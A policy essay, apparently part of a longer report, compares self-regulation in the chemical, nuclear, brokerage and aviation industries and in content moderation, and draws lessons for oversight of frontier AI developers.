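OpenAI backs a national bill called the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic published a proposal in 2025 for a law that would require the largest developers to disclose their safety practices, which either Congress or a state could adopt. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and considers Anthropic's proposal one of the lightest. It was surprised to find no security measures in the proposal, although Anthropic's own policy addresses the theft of model weights.

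SB 53 could serve as a model for Congress, and it already allows California to accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, but ARI thinks it would be too weak for the whole country. A national version with no audits and no power to judge frameworks would give companies a single set of rules. If it also pre-empted state laws, it would end Illinois's audits before the first one took place and New York's office before it had made many rules. Pre-emption would be worth accepting if the federal law included both audits and an office that could make rules.

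## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

The laws on frontier AI are too new to show whether companies will follow safety rules they wrote for themselves. Chemical makers, nuclear operators, brokers and aircraft manufacturers have decades of experience with such rules. When one company has a serious accident, the public may distrust the whole industry, so each company benefits when the others are careful. But each would also like the others to bear the cost of safety. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three resulting problems. Careless companies may join a scheme to hide among careful ones (adverse selection), members may stop trying once they have joined (moral hazard), and companies that contribute nothing may still benefit from the industry's better reputation (free riding).

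### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no minimum level of performance. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste without specifying an amount, so a company could comply with a small reduction, such as using less office paper.

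Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade. One of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough by comparing members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

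Federal law required the plants to report how much they released of each listed toxic chemical. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, using the quantity of a spill that triggers emergency reporting:

weighted emissions = sum of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity) over all the chemicals.

The reportable quantity is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated what each plant would normally emit each year, given its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate. A plant improved on this measure only if it cut its emissions faster than similar plants did.

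Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, which fits the idea that they joined so that the programme's good name would protect them. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but only non-members began improving faster after 1990.

King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm. When they compared each firm with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test was weak because it relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The safer conclusion is that membership did not make firms clean up faster.

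The programme's record on accidents is better. Between 1988 and 2001, participation reduced accidents by between 0.66 and 2.99 per 100 plants a year, depending on the statistical method. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

The association later required outside certification. From 2005, independent auditors visited each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and members had to renew their certificates every three years. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on average emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*,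 found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants either.

The auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing pollution and safety, not whether it met a limit on emissions. This is a concern for AI because the audits that AI companies have promised also mostly cover procedures.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry and described how it works.

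INPO inspects each nuclear site every two years. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks there and several more weeks preparing and writing its report. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on long loan from the industry, and the rest are staff from other utilities who join for that one visit. The team watches operators handle simulated emergencies and examines maintenance, training and the plant's response to earlier problems.

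Each plant then gets a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and tells them every plant's grade. The chief executive of a plant with a 4 must explain it on the spot, and a 5 triggers a shutdown. The industry's mutual insurer also sees the grades and charges the best plants less. A utility that left INPO would probably lose its insurance.

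Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes this system, drawing on well over a hundred interviews. The title refers to the utilities' belief that one more accident could ruin all of them. American law also gives them a direct financial stake in each other's safety. Reddy's blog post on AI insurance points out that after a major nuclear accident, every operator may have to contribute to the compensation, wherever the accident happened.

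INPO's peer pressure still needed help from the government. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the company's response did not satisfy it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a plan for reopening, a panel INPO had convened condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

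By 2011, the industry had cut its rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of the 1980s level and had far fewer emergency shutdowns. It is hard to know how much of this improvement was due to INPO. Every American nuclear utility belongs to it, so members can't be compared with non-members, as they could in the chemical industry. The regulator was also inspecting the same plants throughout. And because INPO shows its grades only to insiders, the public can't check whether it grades plants too generously. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

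The arrangement is now under strain. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, April 2026) reported that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot scheme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Many of the start-ups have never built a reactor and see INPO as more red tape. Meanwhile, the NRC plans fewer inspections, which its chair justifies by citing the industry's strong safety culture. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*, recent developments have also challenged the NRC's independence. INPO's success is a poor reason to weaken the NRC if INPO works partly because it is backed by a strong regulator.

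### FINRA and the brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Membership is compulsory, so a firm that FINRA expels can no longer trade securities for the public. FINRA examines its members, investigates complaints and can impose fines, suspensions and permanent bans. Members fund its $1.3 billion budget through fees, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

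In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) explains how the SEC keeps control of FINRA. The SEC requires a majority of independent directors on FINRA's board. FINRA must submit major rule changes for public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. A broker can appeal a FINRA penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

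FINRA and its predecessor have missed serious misconduct. In 1994 researchers noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. The SEC afterwards required the market's self-regulator to give the public more seats on its board. FINRA created a whistleblower office after it came to light that Bernard Madoff, a prominent member of the industry, had run one of the largest frauds in history. Thomas thinks such reforms are a strength, because a new body could copy them from the start. But he gives no measure of how much misconduct FINRA prevents, so FINRA's long survival is weaker evidence than the emissions data for Responsible Care. FINRA does show that rivals can legally enforce strict rules on each other if Congress gives them the authority and a public agency supervises them.

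### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before it can carry passengers, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, so it allows some of the manufacturer's employees to approve technical work on its behalf. For a long time the system seemed to work. Major airline accidents fell from about 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five in 1991, even though the number of flights grew at least tenfold. In 2011 the Deepwater Horizon commission praised delegated certification as a good example of government and industry sharing experts.

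Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set it off repeatedly on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and FAA officials did not fully understand the change. In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and been too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing was checking it properly. The panel also reported signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who did certification work for the FAA. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

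The FAA had more power over Boeing than any American regulator has over an AI company, because it could refuse to let the 737 MAX fly. That power did little good while the FAA got its information mainly from employees of Boeing, which wanted the plane approved. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each company employee who does certification work on the agency's behalf and by forbidding companies to interfere with those employees.

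AI developers also change their products late in development. A regulator or evaluator that approves a model based on early tests could make the same mistake if the developer then retrains the model or gives it access to new tools. To prevent this, developers would have to report such changes, and outsiders would need to repeat at least some of the tests.

### Private rules with public enforcement

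In the early 1990s, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, two scholars of regulation, proposed a middle course called enforced self-regulation. Each company writes rules that suit its business and submits them to a public agency, which approves them or sends them back for improvement. The company's compliance staff do most of the checking, and the agency audits their work. If managers overrule the compliance staff, the staff must tell the agency. A company that breaks its approved rules breaks the law.

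The duty to tell the agency would matter a great deal in AI. If OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, as *The New York Times* reported, the company's safety staff would have had to inform the regulator at the time under such a duty. Approval matters just as much. California makes companies follow their own frameworks but does not approve them. The EU comes closer to requiring approval, because its regulator can find a framework inadequate.

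Offshore oil is a partial test of this approach. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required each operator to write a safety case and get a regulator to accept it. The United States relied more on detailed rules and voluntary standards. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, even though many of the same companies worked in both. Other differences may explain some of the gap, but the companies could evidently operate more safely than they did in America.

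The American standards for offshore drilling came largely from the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbies for the industry. Industry officials told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the institute increasingly proposed safety standards that almost every operator could easily meet. The commission therefore recommended a separate safety body with no lobbying role. The same separation would make sense for the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

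Enforced self-regulation is demanding for the public agency, which has to judge a different set of rules for each company. A company that understands its technology better than the agency does can write rules that look strict but are easy to satisfy. With about a dozen frontier developers, the work should be manageable, but only if the agency can hire people who can spot such rules.

### Meta's Oversight Board and the Global Network Initiative

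One example of self-regulation in the technology industry is the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. In a discussion published by Lawfare, board member Kenji Yoshino compares the board's work to a court's. The board first asks whether Meta followed its own published standards, and then whether the decision respects international human rights law.

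One lesson in Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* is to use human rights law, an outside standard that a company can't rewrite when it becomes inconvenient. The article also recommends publishing an oversight body's decisions, its reasons and the company's responses, so that people can criticise them and use them as precedents. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust falls short of this because the reviews it can request of the company's Risk Reports are private.

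Meta must obey its Oversight Board's decisions about individual posts, but the board's policy advice is not binding. In its own account of its record, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board credits its recommendations with changing Meta's policies and enforcement. But in January 2025 Meta changed its approach to fact-checking and moderation without consulting the board. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that a coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and others urged the board to resign. A body that can reverse individual decisions but not policy changes has little control over the most important choices. An AI evaluator would be in the same position if it could object to one release but the company could still rewrite its safety framework.

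On 1 October 2026, two days after the Accord was signed, the board published an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*. The title fairly summarizes the board's own experience with Meta.

The Global Network Initiative brings together technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. The companies promise to protect users' privacy and free expression when governments demand data or censorship. Independent assessors periodically check whether each company is keeping that promise, and a board that includes the company's critics reviews the results. This gives outsiders a formal role they lack in the Frontier Model Forum.

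The GNI also shows how secrecy can undermine an assessment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left the GNI in 2013 after revelations about American surveillance. It argued that it could no longer vouch for the assessments, because the law barred companies from telling assessors what the government had made the companies do. AI companies now work closely with governments on classified risks, so evaluators may face the same problem. Evaluators could at least state publicly which subjects a company was not allowed to discuss.

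*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four recent open letters on AI and finds that all four treat independent oversight as essential and three call for shared standards. Pielemeier directs the GNI, which helped organise one of the letters. That letter argues that assessments are more effective when companies, academics, technical experts and civil society groups develop the criteria together. But few people signed more than one letter, which Pielemeier sees as a sign that the groups are not coordinating. Companies can more easily ignore several competing sets of demands than a single shared one.

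### How frontier AI compares

Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives Andrew King's view that effective programmes have three things in common: pressure from governments or campaigners, clear and impartial evaluation (often by third parties), and a forum for revising the rules. The four industries suggest a similar list, plus a loss that all members share.

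| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA | Boeing and the FAA | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable conduct | Emissions data, but no targets in the codes | Plant data and grades | Trading records, detailed rules | Detailed design standards | Disputed tests; thresholds mostly in words |
| Inspection | Self-assessment; outside audits of procedures from 2005 | Every two years, by peers | Regular examinations | Largely by Boeing's staff | By invitation |
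| Expulsion or penalty | No expulsions in the first decade | Dearer insurance, pressure on executives | Fines and bans | Refusal of a certificate | None under the Accord; fines under some laws |
| State power | General environmental law | The NRC can close a plant | The SEC can change rules and act itself | The FAA must approve the aircraft | Strong in the EU, limited in the US |
| Shared loss | Reputation | Reputation and compensation costs | Limited | Mostly Boeing's | Uncertain |

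Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most. Boeing met most of the conditions and still failed, which suggests that the other conditions achieve little without independent inspection. Responsible Care added inspection but did not require results, and its members' emissions did not measurably improve relative to those of other plants.

AI is weakest on measurement. King and Lenox could compare chemical firms because a pound of arsenic is the same at every plant and the law required every plant to report it. AI has no comparable unit of danger. Governments could require companies to report some counts in a standard form, such as how often a model enters a system without permission per million test runs. But these figures would be little help in estimating the risk of rare catastrophes, and a company that looked less carefully for incidents would report fewer of them.

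Outside inspection of AI companies has begun on a small scale. In 2011, INPO had about 400 employees, including 250 technical staff, for 26 utilities, while METR has 27 technical staff. AI companies could lend people to an inspection body, as the utilities do. But the utilities mostly served separate regions and had little to lose by showing each other their methods. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would learn secrets very valuable to OpenAI, so permanent staff would have to do most of the sensitive work.

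The threat of expulsion deters only companies that need to be members. A broker can't do business without FINRA membership, but a company that left the Frontier Model Forum could go on selling its models. Thomas proposes that Congress make membership of an AI self-regulator compulsory and give a new agency the final say over its rules and penalties. If membership stayed voluntary, governments could still use their spending to put pressure on developers. RAND outlines a programme in which the government would authorise AI developers for federal use. Losing the authorisation would cost a company money, although that might not deter one with few government customers.

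A credible threat of state action also keeps most firms compliant. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care, suggests that most firms may comply voluntarily only if someone forces the few free riders to comply too. The US nuclear regulator can close a plant under rules that everyone knows in advance, but no US agency has comparable power over AI developers.

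The shared fear that drives INPO may be weaker in AI. After Three Mile Island, Americans turned against nuclear power in general. If an AI company has an accident, its rivals may gain because customers can switch to them. OpenAI released Astra six weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. A disaster that killed many people would probably bring restrictions on every developer, but AI companies would have to act before it happened, whereas INPO was founded after Three Mile Island. A law could make companies share the losses from a future catastrophe by requiring all large developers to contribute to compensation when one of them causes it. Private insurance could cover only a small part of the cost. According to Thomas, private insurers cover a nuclear site for just $500 million, less than they may provide for a single airliner.

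Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw on aviation and nuclear power to argue that industry bodies can use companies' expertise to address new risks. Having few frontier developers helps, because a dozen companies can negotiate with and monitor each other more easily than 3,000 brokers can. But it also makes each company harder to discipline, because suspending a leading AI model could disrupt millions of customers, while expelling a small brokerage hardly affects the market.

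The speed of change is a bigger difference. INPO inspects fixed plants with a few well-understood designs, so a visit every two years is enough. An AI company may release several models in that time and change its safety policy even more often. FINRA's fast track for minor rules, which take effect at once but which the SEC can reverse, suits AI better than INPO's schedule. Inspectors would also have to be present continuously or return before each major release.

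Foreign developers are the hardest to include. A reactor can't move abroad, and an American airline can't carry passengers on a foreign-built airliner without the FAA's approval. A government could similarly require any company that sells AI services in its market to join a scheme, wherever the company is based. It could do little about model weights that a foreign developer had already put online.
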